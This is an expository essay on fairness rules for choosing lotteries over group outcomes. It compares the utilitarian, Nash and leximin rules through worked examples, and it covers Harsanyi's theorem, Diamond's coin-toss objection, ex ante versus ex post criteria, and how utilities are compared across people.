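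In the six-agent example, the Nash rule gives *a* probability 5/6. If this were raised to 1, each of the five would gain 20 per cent, and their total gain of 100 per cent would equal the sixth agent's loss. If it were lowered to 1/2, each of the five would lose 40 per cent, and their total loss of 200 per cent would equal the sixth agent's gain, since that agent's chance would triple.

Unlike the utilitarian and Nash rules, leximin doesn't let gains to other agents make up for a loss to the worst-off agent. Suppose a change lowers one agent's expected utility from 0.2 to 0.19 and raises another's from 0.5 to 1. The sum rises from 0.7 to 1.19 and the product from 0.1 to 0.19, but leximin ranks the change as a loss because the lowest utility has fallen. Adding a thousand more agents who go from 0.5 to 1 wouldn't alter that ranking, which can be hard to accept when the loss is so small.

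### One family with leximin at its limit

The three rules belong to a single family. For a number *r* no greater than 1, choose the lottery that maximises

Σᵢ *u*ᵢ^*r* / *r*.

With *r* = 1, the formula is the sum of utilities, which gives the utilitarian rule. The formula is undefined at *r* = 0, but subtracting the constant 1/*r* from each term doesn't affect which lottery is best, and (*u*^*r* − 1)/*r* tends to the natural logarithm of *u* as *r* tends to 0. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of utilities, so this limit gives the Nash rule. As *r* tends to minus infinity, the choice approaches leximin's.

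*When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) uses an equivalent version of the family called the *p*-mean. Engineers who study communication networks call the family *α*-fairness, with *α* equal to 1 − *r*. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains that their version makes the trade-offs easy to see. If one agent has utility *u*ᵢ and a better-off agent has *u*ⱼ, a small gain for the worse-off agent makes up for a loss (*u*ⱼ/*u*ᵢ)^*α* times as large for the other.

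We can solve the six-agent example for every *r* below 1. The derivative of *u*^*r*/*r* is *u*^(*r* − 1), so a small increase in *p* adds to the score at the rate 5*p*^(*r* − 1) and subtracts from it at the rate (1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1). Setting these equal gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 5^(1/(1 − *r*)).

At *r* = −1 the right-hand side is the square root of 5, about 2.236, so *p* is 2.236/3.236, about 0.69. The table gives other values. Its last column shows the largest loss to an agent at 0.8 that a small gain of one unit to an agent at 0.2 can offset.

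| *r* | Probability of *a* | Loss at 0.8 that a unit gain at 0.2 offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.83 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.69 | 16 |
| −3 | 0.60 | 256 |
| −9 | 0.54 | about 1 million |
| towards −∞ (leximin) | towards 0.5 | no limit |

The odds on *a* match the group's five-to-one split only at *r* = 0. When *r* is between 0 and 1, an agent can get less than 1/*n*. At *r* = 1/2, for example, the sixth agent's chance is 1/26. Aziz and colleagues report that this can't happen when *r* is 0 or below.

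When *r* = −1, maximising the score means minimising the sum of 1/*u*ᵢ. If the group draws a new outcome every day, 1/*u*ᵢ is the average number of days that agent *i* waits for a liked outcome. Under the Nash rule, the five agents wait 1.2 days each and the sixth waits 6, a total of 12. Under leximin all six wait 2 days, also a total of 12. The lowest possible total is about 10.5, reached when *p* is 0.69. According to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018), the case *r* = −1 also corresponds to the way TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable data transfer, divides bandwidth between connections.

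The vectors (0.25, 0.25) and (0.2, 1) show how very negative values of *r* lead towards leximin, which ranks the first vector higher. For negative *r*, the vector with the lower sum of *u*^*r* scores higher. At *r* = −1, the sums are 8 for (0.25, 0.25) and 6 for (0.2, 1), so the second vector ranks higher. It still does at *r* = −3, where the sums are 128 and 126. At *r* = −4, they are 512 and 626, so the first vector ranks higher, as it does under leximin.

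The same thing happens with any two vectors of positive utilities that leximin doesn't rank equal. Suppose we sort both vectors and cross out the lowest entries while they match. Let *m* be the next entry of the worse vector and *M* the next entry of the better one, so *M* is larger than *m*. The worse vector's remaining sum is then at least *m*^*r*. The better vector has at most *n* entries left, none below *M*, so its remaining sum is at most *n* times *M*^*r*. The ratio of *m*^*r* to *M*^*r* is (*M*/*m*)^(−*r*), which grows without limit as *r* falls. Once it exceeds *n*, the score ranks the pair as leximin does.

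The closer *m* and *M* are, the further *r* has to fall, so no single value of *r* works for every pair. This fits the proof that no real-valued function can reproduce the leximin ranking. The chosen lottery's utilities still converge to those of the leximin lottery as *r* falls. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives an argument for this for users who share a network's capacity.

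### Groups in which no two agents are alike

The three rules can disagree even when no two agents have identical preferences, as some do in the six-agent example. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) gives a profile with four agents. The first likes *a* and *b*, the second *a* and *c*, the third *a* and *d*, and the fourth *b*, *c* and *d*.

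The utilitarian rule picks *a*, which pleases three agents. For the other two rules, symmetry lets us give *b*, *c* and *d* the same probability, *q*. The first three agents then each have an expected utility of 1 − 2*q*, and the fourth has 3*q*. Leximin makes these equal, so *q* is 1/5, *a* has probability 2/5 and everyone has an expected utility of 0.6. The Nash rule maximises (1 − 2*q*)³ × 3*q*, which peaks at *q* = 1/8. Then *a* has probability 5/8, the first three agents each have an expected utility of 0.75 and the fourth has 0.375. Total expected utility is 3 under the utilitarian rule, 2.625 under Nash and 2.4 under leximin.

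The rules may also give positive probability to different outcomes. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) give an example with seven agents: two like only *a*, three like *a* and *b*, one likes *b* and *c*, and one likes only *c*. Leximin divides the probability equally between *a* and *c*, because any weight on *b* would push *a* or *c* below 1/2 and leave the agents who like only that outcome worse off. The Nash rule gives *a* 2/3, *b* 1/12 and *c* 1/4. A little weight on *b* helps the four agents who like it, and their proportional gains outweigh the proportional losses of those who like only *a* or only *c*.

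Aziz and colleagues measured how much total utility the Nash rule and leximin give up for fairness, using random profiles in which each agent likes or dislikes each outcome. They generated 100 profiles for each of 36 combinations of between 3 and 20 agents and between 3 and 20 outcomes. In every combination, the Nash rule averaged at least 88 per cent of the largest possible total, while leximin averaged between 75 and 93 per cent. In the worst single profile, the Nash rule reached 70 per cent and leximin 36 per cent. People's preferences are unlikely to resemble random draws, so these averages are only a rough guide to what a real group would lose.

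The rules differ much more in their worst cases. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that with *m* outcomes, the Nash rule always achieves at least 2/√*m* − 2/*m* of the largest possible total utility, while leximin guarantees only 1/*m*. With 100 outcomes, these guarantees are 18 per cent and 1 per cent. Leximin does badly when a large crowd likes only the first outcome and each of the other outcomes has a single supporter. It gives every outcome a probability of 1/*m*, so the crowd almost never gets the outcome it likes.

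Michorzewski and colleagues show that no rule giving each of the *n* agents at least 1/*n* can guarantee more than 2/√*m* of the largest total utility, where *m* is the number of outcomes. With 100 outcomes, that limit is 20 per cent. The Nash rule's guarantee is therefore close to the best available to such rules. Judging rules by total utility favours the utilitarian rule, but that alone doesn't explain why leximin's guarantee is so much weaker than the Nash rule's.

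Leximin does best of the three rules when they are judged by the lowest expected utility. If *n* − 1 agents like only *a* and one likes only *b*, the Nash rule gives the lone agent 1/*n*, whereas leximin gives 1/2. With 100 agents, *b* is chosen with a probability of 1 per cent under the Nash rule and 50 per cent under leximin. The Nash rule therefore achieves only 2/*n* of the best possible lowest utility in this case. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) finds that the Nash rule guarantees roughly the same fraction across all profiles. The utilitarian rule guarantees no positive fraction, since it gives the lone agent zero in this example.

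### Private goods, where leximin and Nash agree

So far, each outcome has been public, meaning that everyone who likes it benefits when it occurs. Leximin and the Nash rule always select the same expected-utility vector in one class of problems with private goods, where each item goes to one person. In this class, each agent either wants an item or has no use for it, and an agent's utility is the number of wanted items received. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove this in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*.

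Suppose three people want a concert ticket, only the third also wants a museum pass, and each item is worth 1 to anyone who wants it. Leximin and the Nash rule both give the pass to the third person and the ticket to one of the other two by a fair draw, so the expected utilities are (1/2, 1/2, 1).

The proof uses two facts about such problems. First, an efficient lottery never gives an item to someone who has no use for it when someone else wants it. Its total utility is therefore the number of items that at least one person wants, so the total is the same under leximin and Nash. Second, people can trade chances one for one. If two people want the same item, each percentage point of chance that one gives up can go to the other.

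Now suppose the Nash rule selected a different vector from leximin. Because the totals are equal, Halpern and colleagues can show that some set of agents at the bottom of the Nash vector would together get more under leximin. Some item that one of these agents wants must then go, with positive probability, to an agent outside the set who has more than anyone in it. Call the poorer agent's expected utility *u* and the richer agent's *v*. Transferring a small probability *ε* of getting the item changes the product of the two from *uv* to

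(*u* + *ε*)(*v* − *ε*) = *uv* + *ε*(*v* − *u* − *ε*),

which is larger when *ε* is less than *v* − *u*. So the vector didn't have the largest product after all.

This argument requires only that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, which is true for every *r* below 1. Every rule in the family except the utilitarian one therefore makes the same choice. The utilitarian rule allows that choice too, but it also allows giving both the ticket and the pass to the third person, because the total is 2 either way.

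Because everyone shares a public outcome, raising one agent's chance of a preferred outcome can lower the chances of several others. In the six-agent example, moving one percentage point of probability from *a* to *b* takes a point from each of five people and gives a point to one. The Nash rule shifts probability only until each of the five has five times the sixth agent's chance. Leximin continues until all six have equal chances, no matter how many people lose for each one who gains.

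The rules can disagree even when total utility is fixed. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can meet on Monday, agents 1 and 3 on Tuesday, and agents 4 and 5 on Wednesday. Two people attend whichever evening the group chooses, so the total is always 2. Leximin gives each evening a probability of 1/3, because agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 each have only one evening. The Nash rule gives Monday and Tuesday 0.3 each and Wednesday 0.4. Moving probability from Monday to Wednesday hurts agent 2 as much as it helps agent 4, but it also takes from agent 1, who has two evenings, to help agent 5, who has one. With private goods, we could transfer from agent 1 to agent 5 without also transferring from agent 2 to agent 4.

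The agreement also depends on the utilities being 0 or 1. If one ticket is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, the Nash rule still gives each an even chance. Leximin gives Ana only a 1/3 chance, so that both have an expected utility of 2/3. Shifting probability from Ana to Ben now lowers her expected utility by twice as much as it raises his.

Lin and colleagues find a similar difference when whole items are allocated without a lottery and each item is worth either 1 or some larger number *k* to each agent. Their standard is that no agent should prefer another's bundle once any single item has been removed from it. Every allocation that maximises the Nash product meets this standard. Leximin guarantees an agent only a fraction 1/*k* of what the standard requires, so the guarantee shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

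## Should fairness be judged by chances or by results?

Leximin on expected utilities judges a lottery before anyone knows its result. The main case against doing so starts from a theorem that Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. A group whose ranking of lotteries meets two conditions must rank them by a weighted sum of expected utilities. Leximin doesn't rank lotteries by any such sum, so it must fail one of the conditions.

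The first condition is that the group's ranking of lotteries, like each member's, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it must be better for the group.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short proof. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities both run from 0 to 1. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the group's utility for an outcome worth *a* to Ana and *b* to Ben, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first is between (*a*, *b*) and (0, 0), so Ana and Ben do well together or badly together. The second is between (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*), so one does well when the other does badly. Ana's expected utility is *a*/2 in both cases and Ben's is *b*/2, so by the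 Pareto principle the group must be indifferent. Because the group also maximises expected utility,

½*W*(*a*, *b*) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*),

which gives *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*). By the Pareto principle again, (*a*, 0) is exactly as good as a lottery that yields (1, 0) with probability *a* and (0, 0) otherwise. So *W*(*a*, 0) is *a* times *W*(1, 0), and in the same way *W*(0, *b*) is *b* times *W*(0, 1). The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. If the group treats them alike, the weights are equal.

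Harsanyi took the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, see it more accurately as revealing a tension between rationality, the ex ante Pareto principle and equity. Leximin satisfies the Pareto principle, so it has to give up some of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. It violates continuity, as the example of the one-in-a-million chance showed, and independence, which matters more here.

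### Tossing a coin for a prize

Peter Diamond replied to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose there is one prize for Ana or Ben, worth 1 to whoever gets it, so the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The group could give Ana the prize or toss a coin for it. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, report Diamond's view that the group should toss, because this gives Ben a "fair shake". But the sum of expected utilities is 1 in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the toss.

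The same problem arises for any group that maximises expected utility and doesn't mind who wins, even if its utility isn't a sum of individual utilities. If it assigns the same utility *w* to both outcomes, the expected utility of the toss is ½*w* + ½*w* = *w*, so the group is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a winner directly. The economist Mark Machina gave a version of this problem in 1989, in which a mother with one present and two children prefers a random draw to giving the present to either child directly.

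Leximin ranks the coin toss higher, as Diamond does, because the toss gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, whereas giving the prize to one agent outright leaves the other with 0. Leximin therefore violates independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Leximin ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal. If we mix each of them half and half with (1, 0), the first stays the same and the second becomes the coin toss, which leximin ranks higher.

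Leximin can even reverse a strict ranking when both options are mixed with the same third option. Suppose Ben gets a small consolation when Ana wins, so the outcomes are (1, 0.1) if Ana wins and (0, 1) if Ben wins. Leximin ranks the first higher. If each is mixed in equal parts with (1, 0.1), the first stays the same and the second becomes (0.5, 0.55), which now ranks higher.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a group should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen objected that this begs the question, since Diamond's example casts doubt on whether those standards should include independence for a group. Harsanyi also argued that Ana and Ben had already been through a "great lottery of life", which decided who would be Ana and who would be Ben. He concluded that the toss adds nothing, because before that lottery each had an equal chance of being the winner. Mongin and Pivato consider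 this the deeper reply, but note a later argument that lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes need not obey the same axioms.

There are also reasons to toss a coin that have nothing to do with the value of chances. The economist Uzi Segal's lecture *Randomization and Fairness* considers how to allocate kidneys or seats on the last helicopter out of Saigon. With a draw, no one has to decide how much a claimant's age, family or contribution to society should count. That could justify a lottery even for a group that agrees with Harsanyi, but it wouldn't show that the group should make the lowest expected utility as high as possible.

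In 1992, Larry Epstein and Segal proposed two conditions to replace independence. The first says that if the group ranks two lotteries equal but its members disagree about them, tossing a coin between the two is better than either. Leximin satisfies this because it ranks the average of two different tied vectors above both. The second, mixture symmetry, says that if two lotteries tie, mixing them with weights 3/4 and 1/4 is as good as mixing them with the weights swapped, and likewise for other weights. Leximin satisfies this for two agents but not for three. For example, the vectors (0.2, 0.4, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) tie, but their mixtures are (0.25, 0.475, 0.575) and (0.35, 0.625, 0.325), and leximin prefers the second because its lowest entry is higher. Epstein and Segal's conditions lead to a score that adds squares and products of expected utilities to a weighted sum, so someone can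 accept Diamond's example without accepting leximin.

### Worse whichever way the coin lands

Many theories of individual choice drop independence but keep a weaker condition called statewise dominance. Under this condition, one option is better than another if its result is better however things turn out. Leximin on expected utilities also violates this condition.

Suppose Ana and Ben can have a utility of 4 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 4.5, so leximin on expected utilities ranks it above the certain (4, 4). But the result will be either (9, 0) or (0, 9), and leximin ranks both below (4, 4). The group would be choosing the toss while knowing that the result will be worse, by its own criterion, than the option it turned down.

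Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects to every criterion that applies a concern for equality to expected utilities. In his example, climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. But such a criterion counts the change as harmless if nobody's expected utility falls.

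He argues for dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the group's values and already knows how the coin will land. The group should follow this adviser's advice about which option to take. Here the group doesn't need to hear the advice, because it would be the same for heads and for tails.

The Nash rule has the same problem. The product of expected utilities is 20.25 for the toss and 16 for (4, 4), but the product of the actual utilities is 0 after either result of the toss. The utilitarian rule avoids this problem because total utility is 9 both in expectation and after either result, compared with 8 for (4, 4).

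One defence of the toss is that Ana and Ben both prefer it. Refusing to let them toss would override a unanimous preference for the sake of equality between the two people who hold it. Fleurbaey replies that they agree only because neither knows who will win. With full information, one of them would object, and welfare economists normally give informed preferences more weight than uninformed ones. The group can't know which of them would object, but an impartial group doesn't need to, because it already knows that one person will have 9 and the other 0.

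This reply is strong when someone else has to choose for Ana and Ben, but weaker when they choose for themselves, since each may knowingly accept the risk of being the one with 0. Even then, their acceptance of the risk only supports lotteries that everyone prefers. Mongin and Pivato take another example from Adler and Sanchirico's *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), in which the choice is between a sure (3, 1) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). The lottery gives each agent an expected utility of 2, so leximin on expected utilities ranks it higher, although Ana's expected utility falls from 3 to 2 and one of them is certain to end up with 0. Ana hasn't agreed to the lottery, and leximin applied to the final results ranks both (4, 0) and (0, 4) below (3, 1).

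The gain in expectation can also be tiny. Mongin and Pivato compare an even chance of (9, 81) or (81, 9) with an even chance of (25, 64) or (64, 25). Each person's expected utility is 45 in the first lottery and 44.5 in the second, so leximin ranks the first higher, even though whoever turns out to be worse off gets 9 instead of 25.

In Diamond's example, preferring the coin toss conflicts with a version of dominance that covers ties. Giving the prize to Ana results in (1, 0) whether the coin lands heads or tails. Tossing for it results in (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. An impartial group considers these results equally good, so the two options do equally well however the coin lands, and this version of dominance requires the group to be indifferent between them. Anyone who prefers the toss must either reject this version or say that the utilities leave out something important about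 the results.

These objections have much less force under time-sharing, because Ana and Ben then really do average 4.5 each.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose Ana has won the toss but not yet received the prize. The expected utilities are now (1, 0). If the group applies leximin again, it should hold a second toss, because that would restore them to (0.5, 0.5). The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the group never awards the prize. Several economists raised this objection to judging fairness by chances, including Roger Myerson, who proved theorems about the timing of social choices in 1981.

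Peter Hammond used the problem to argue for judging results. As Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), Hammond required that a group carry out the plans it makes and that its decisions depend only on what can still happen. A group that tosses a coin because chances matter can't meet both requirements, because when it comes to hand over the prize, what can still happen is the same as if there had been no toss.

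Epstein and Segal reject the second requirement. They think the group should calculate expected utilities at a fixed date before the toss and keep to the lottery it chose then. Ben has already had his half chance, so another toss would add nothing. People seem to reason this way in practice, since a loser who demands a second toss is usually told that the first one settled the matter.

This answers the objection, but the group must now choose the date from which it calculates expectations. If it chooses a date before the great lottery of life, everyone has already had equal chances of everything, and there is no reason to toss a coin for anything. If it recalculates at every decision, it must again keep tossing forever. A natural choice is the moment when the group first faces the decision, but that can be hard to identify. For example, a club that draws its meeting day every month must decide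 whether last month's losers should have the same chances as everyone else this month.

Fleurbaey uses a series of small changes to test how much the toss itself matters. Suppose a device selects the winner and has that person's name written on it. If the name is Ana, using the device is the same as giving Ana the prize, and an impartial group should consider it just as good if the name is Ben. It shouldn't matter, then, if the group can't read the name. A coin is also a deterministic device, because the way someone tosses it fixes the winner. A toss should therefore be no better than giving Ana the prize.

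Fleurbaey accepts that a coin toss would still be better if Ana had been chosen because she was, say, the niece of the king's butler. To make giving Ana the prize equivalent to tossing a coin, he supposes that an earlier toss picked her. That concedes a good deal to Diamond, because giving Ana the prize is now acceptable because the selection was fair. His remaining point is that one fair selection is enough, and Epstein and Segal agree.

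The philosopher John Broome replies instead that a fair chance belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss differs from losing because nobody considered you. Suppose Ben's utility is 0 if the group gives Ana the prize without a toss, but 0.1 if he loses a fair toss. The toss then leads to (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1), both of which are better than (1, 0). Tossing is now better even under the utilitarian rule, without violating independence or dominance. There is also no reason to toss again, since the outcome already includes the loser's fair chance.

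If outcomes can include features of the lottery, independence rules out very little, because whenever somebody's choices seem to violate it, we can add some feature of the lottery to the outcomes and remove the violation. Fleurbaey calls this a classical dilemma. We also have to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

Broome's reply doesn't help leximin much either. Once the outcomes include the value of a fair chance, the group no longer needs expected utilities to explain why tossing is better. The reply also doesn't remove the earlier violation of dominance. Leximin would rank the result (9, 0) at least as high as (4, 4) only if having had a fair chance raised the loser's utility from 0 to at least 4.

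### Judging the results

A group that wants to satisfy dominance can score each outcome for fairness and then average the scores, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. One such ex post criterion is the expected lowest utility. Another scores each outcome by summing a concave function of each agent's utility, such as the square root, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with lower utility.

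The first two options in the table are the ones Ana and Ben faced above. In the third, either both get 9 or both get 0.

| Criterion | Sure (4, 4) | Even chance of (9, 0) or (0, 9) | Even chance of (9, 9) or (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Expected equally-distributed equivalent (square root) | 4 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

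The sum of square roots rules out the unequal gamble, but it also rules out the shared one. Ana and Ben both prefer the shared gamble to 4 for certain, and the shared gamble can't produce inequality. Their utilities already reflect their attitudes to risk, so the criterion adds extra caution that has nothing to do with fairness.

Fleurbaey's alternative, in the last row, corrects this. The equally-distributed equivalent of an outcome is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. With the square root, we average the square roots of the agents' utilities and square the result. For (9, 0), the average is 1.5, so the equivalent is 2.25. When everyone has the same utility, the equivalent is that utility, and averaging it over the lottery gives each person's expected utility. The group therefore accepts the shared gamble and rejects the unequal one.

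Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must take this form if it satisfies dominance and respects unanimous preferences in two special cases, when there is no risk and when everyone is certain to end up equal. Different concave functions express different degrees of concern for equality. The utilitarian rule, which uses the plain average, expresses none, and the expected lowest utility is the opposite extreme. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that a group must use that extreme, maximin on the results, if it maximises expected utility, respects unanimity in both special cases, and ranks sure outcomes without regard to anyone's attitude to risk. The result also needs some mild further assumptions.

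Leximin also has an ex post version. We sort the utilities within each outcome, average the lowest entries using the lottery's probabilities, then do the same for the second-lowest entries, and so on. We then apply leximin to the lists of averages. The unequal gamble has the list (0, 9), because somebody always gets 0, so it ranks below (4, 4). Fleurbaey gives a set of axioms that only this criterion satisfies, and notes that leximin on expected utilities satisfies all of them except dominance.

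Judging fairness by chances rather than results can change which policy is chosen. In one of Fleurbaey's examples, poor people have a low risk of some loss and richer people have a high risk. The government considers compulsory full insurance at one price for everyone. Leximin on expected utilities rejects this policy because it lowers the expected utility of the poor, who are worst off before anyone knows who will suffer the loss. But the policy helps the poor people who do suffer the loss, and they are the worst off afterwards. The only people it hurts are the poor who don't suffer the loss. An ex post criterion, which judges results, would approve the policy if it had enough concern for the worst-off.

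The choice between rescue and prevention raises a similar conflict. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will spend much more to rescue a few identified victims than to prevent future deaths, even when prevention would save more lives. Leximin on expected utilities favors rescue because the identified victims have the lowest chance of survival, while a criterion that counts only deaths favors prevention.

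### What the ex post criteria give up

Diamond's complaint applies to all these criteria. Whether the group tosses a coin or gives Ana the prize, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0, so the two options get the same score.

Results-based criteria can also conflict with common views about disasters. Suppose two people each have an even chance of dying, and survival is worth 1 and death 0. If it is certain that exactly one of them will die, the expected equally-distributed equivalent, again with the square root, is 0.25. If their risks are independent, it is 0.375, and if they live or die together, it is 0.5. So the criterion favours concentrating the deaths in a single disaster. Many people would prefer to avoid a disaster even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Fleurbaey suspects they are worried about the survival of later generations, which the model already takes into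 account. Leximin on expected utilities ranks all three cases equally.

The most serious problem concerns people whom the decision doesn't affect. Suppose Ben has 2 for certain, and Ana can either have 2 for certain or take an even chance of 4 or 0. Ana is indifferent, and Ben's utility is the same either way. With the square root, the equally-distributed equivalent is 2 if Ana plays safe. If she gambles, it is about 2.9 or 0.5, which averages about 1.7, so the group should prefer that she doesn't gamble. The penalty on her gamble also depends on Ben's utility. Under the ex post version of leximin, it disappears if Ben has more than 4, because Ana is then always worse off than Ben.

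The unaffected people might include past generations, who face no risk from today's decisions but whose utilities would still influence which risks their descendants may take. Fleurbaey proves that this influence is hard to avoid. If a ranking satisfies dominance and respects a subgroup's unanimous preference about a risk that its members share equally and that affects nobody else, it must follow a weighted sum of expected utilities, which brings back the utilitarian conclusion. Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge to his own approach. He replies that it may be reasonable to worry about risks that could leave people worse off than their ancestors, a concern similar to the one behind principles of sustainability.

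Leximin on expected utilities avoids this difficulty. An unaffected person adds the same entry to both lists, which doesn't change how the lists rank. The criterion can leave the dead out of the comparison because it violates dominance.

### Combining the two views

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1997. Suppose there are three options for Ana and Ben. In the first, Ana wins for certain. In the second, a coin toss picks one winner. In the third, a coin toss decides whether both win or both lose. Fleurbaey thinks the second is intuitively better than the first, because it gives Ben a chance, and the third is better still, because it also avoids inequality. No criterion discussed so far gives this ranking, but a simple average of two of them does.

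| Criterion | Ana wins | One wins, by a toss | Both win or both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The average has the faults of both criteria. The even chance of (9, 0) or (0, 9) scores 4.5 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, for an average of 2.25. It therefore ranks below a sure (4, 4), which violates the Pareto principle because both agents prefer the gamble. It also ranks above a sure (2, 2), which violates dominance because both of its results have a lower minimum. Changing the weights only moves the point at which one violation replaces the other.

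Ben-Porath and colleagues' own proposal is more general. It uses several sets of weights, each covering every person in every possible result, calculates the weighted average for each set, and takes the smallest average. Mongin and Pivato show that it can produce the same ranking of the three options, but point out that it isn't clear how to choose the weights.

### Restricting the draw to acceptable outcomes

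A group could instead keep leximin on expected utilities but exclude some outcomes from the lottery. This may leave everyone's expected utility unchanged. Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, considers two agents who both value item *a* most, then *b*, then *c*. They could toss a coin to decide who gets all three items, or to decide who gets *a* and who gets *b* and *c*. Either way, each agent has an even chance of getting each item. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, each agent's expected utility is also the same under both lotteries. Leximin then ranks the lotteries equally, so the group can choose the second, which never leaves either agent with nothing.

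Aziz gives a method for any number of agents and items. The agents "eat" their favourite remaining items at equal speed, and the share of an item that an agent eats becomes that agent's probability of getting it. The method then finds a lottery over whole allocations with exactly these probabilities. No agent prefers another's chances before the draw, and if an agent prefers another's bundle afterwards, removing one particular item from that bundle would end the preference.

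Aziz proves that no method can always satisfy a strong version of both guarantees and produce only Pareto efficient allocations. The strong version requires that no agent prefers another's chances under any utilities that fit her own ranking of the items. This version also cannot always be combined with efficiency before the draw. Checking whether given probabilities come from some lottery over allocations that are both efficient and nearly envy-free is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

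When the outcomes aren't bundles of goods, the group could set a minimum utility, which would limit how badly the loser can do but wouldn't restore dominance. If Ana and Ben rule out any outcome that leaves someone below 2, they can't choose the gamble between (9, 0) and (0, 9). They could still choose one between (9, 2) and (2, 9), and leximin would rank that gamble above a sure (4, 4) even though it ranks each of the gamble's possible results below (4, 4).

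A stricter restriction would allow draws only between outcomes that tie for best under leximin. Ana and Ben would then take (4, 4) when available, and toss a coin when there is a single prize. This respects Diamond's intuition, and they never end up with an outcome worse than another available one. But it gives up most of what leximin on expected utilities offers to minorities. If five agents like only *a* and a sixth likes only *b*, leximin ranks *a* above *b* because *a* leaves one person with 0 and *b* leaves five. The group would choose *a* every time, as it would under the ex post version of leximin. With like-or-dislike preferences, both approaches always select an outcome that the most people like, as the utilitarian rule does. The sixth agent gets *b* with probability 1/2 only if the group judges fairness by chances.

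## On whose scale are utilities compared?

Leximin gives priority to whoever expects to do worst, so it needs a way to compare one agent's expected utility with another's. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't provide one, because each agent's unit and zero are arbitrary. Changing them can change the lottery that leximin selects.

Suppose outcome *a* is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2, while *b* is worth 0 to agent 1 and *k* to agent 2. If *a* has probability *p*, the expected utilities are *p* and *k*(1 − *p*). Leximin makes them equal, which gives

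*p* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the group tosses a fair coin. When *k* is 3, *a* has probability 3/4, so agent 2 gets their preferred outcome with probability only 1/4. The Nash rule maximises *kp*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2 for every *k*. The utilitarian rule maximises *p* + *k*(1 − *p*), so it picks *b* for certain once *k* exceeds 1.

Leximin and the utilitarian rule respond to *k* in opposite ways. The utilitarian rule gives agent 2 all the probability because agent 2 gains more from each percentage point, whereas leximin gives agent 2 only a quarter because that is enough to bring agent 2 level with agent 1. Both reasons depend on *k* measuring how much *b* matters to agent 2. If *k* is only a choice of unit, like inches instead of feet, there is no justification for either response.

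Adding a constant to an agent's utilities can matter too. Each row of the table describes the same preferences for agent 2. Agent 1 always gets utility 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*. The last three columns give the probability of *a*.

| Agent 2's utilities from *a* and *b* | Utilitarian rule | Nash rule | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | any | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | any | 3/4 | 3/4 |

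The utilitarian rule depends on the size of each agent's unit, the Nash rule depends on where each agent's zero lies, and leximin depends on both. Changing everyone's scale in the same way does not affect leximin's ranking, so a group of *n* agents that uses leximin has to settle a unit and a zero for every agent after the first, or 2(*n* − 1) numbers in total.

### Reference points that mean the same for everyone

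Two reference points per agent are enough to fix a scale. The group could choose two conditions, each of which it considers equally good for everybody, such as death and full health, which health economists commonly score 0 and 1 for every patient. An agent's preferences about gambles between these conditions then determine the agent's other utilities, just as gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam determined the score for Bangkok. It is then meaningful to say that *b* is worth three times as much to agent 2 as *a* is to agent 1.

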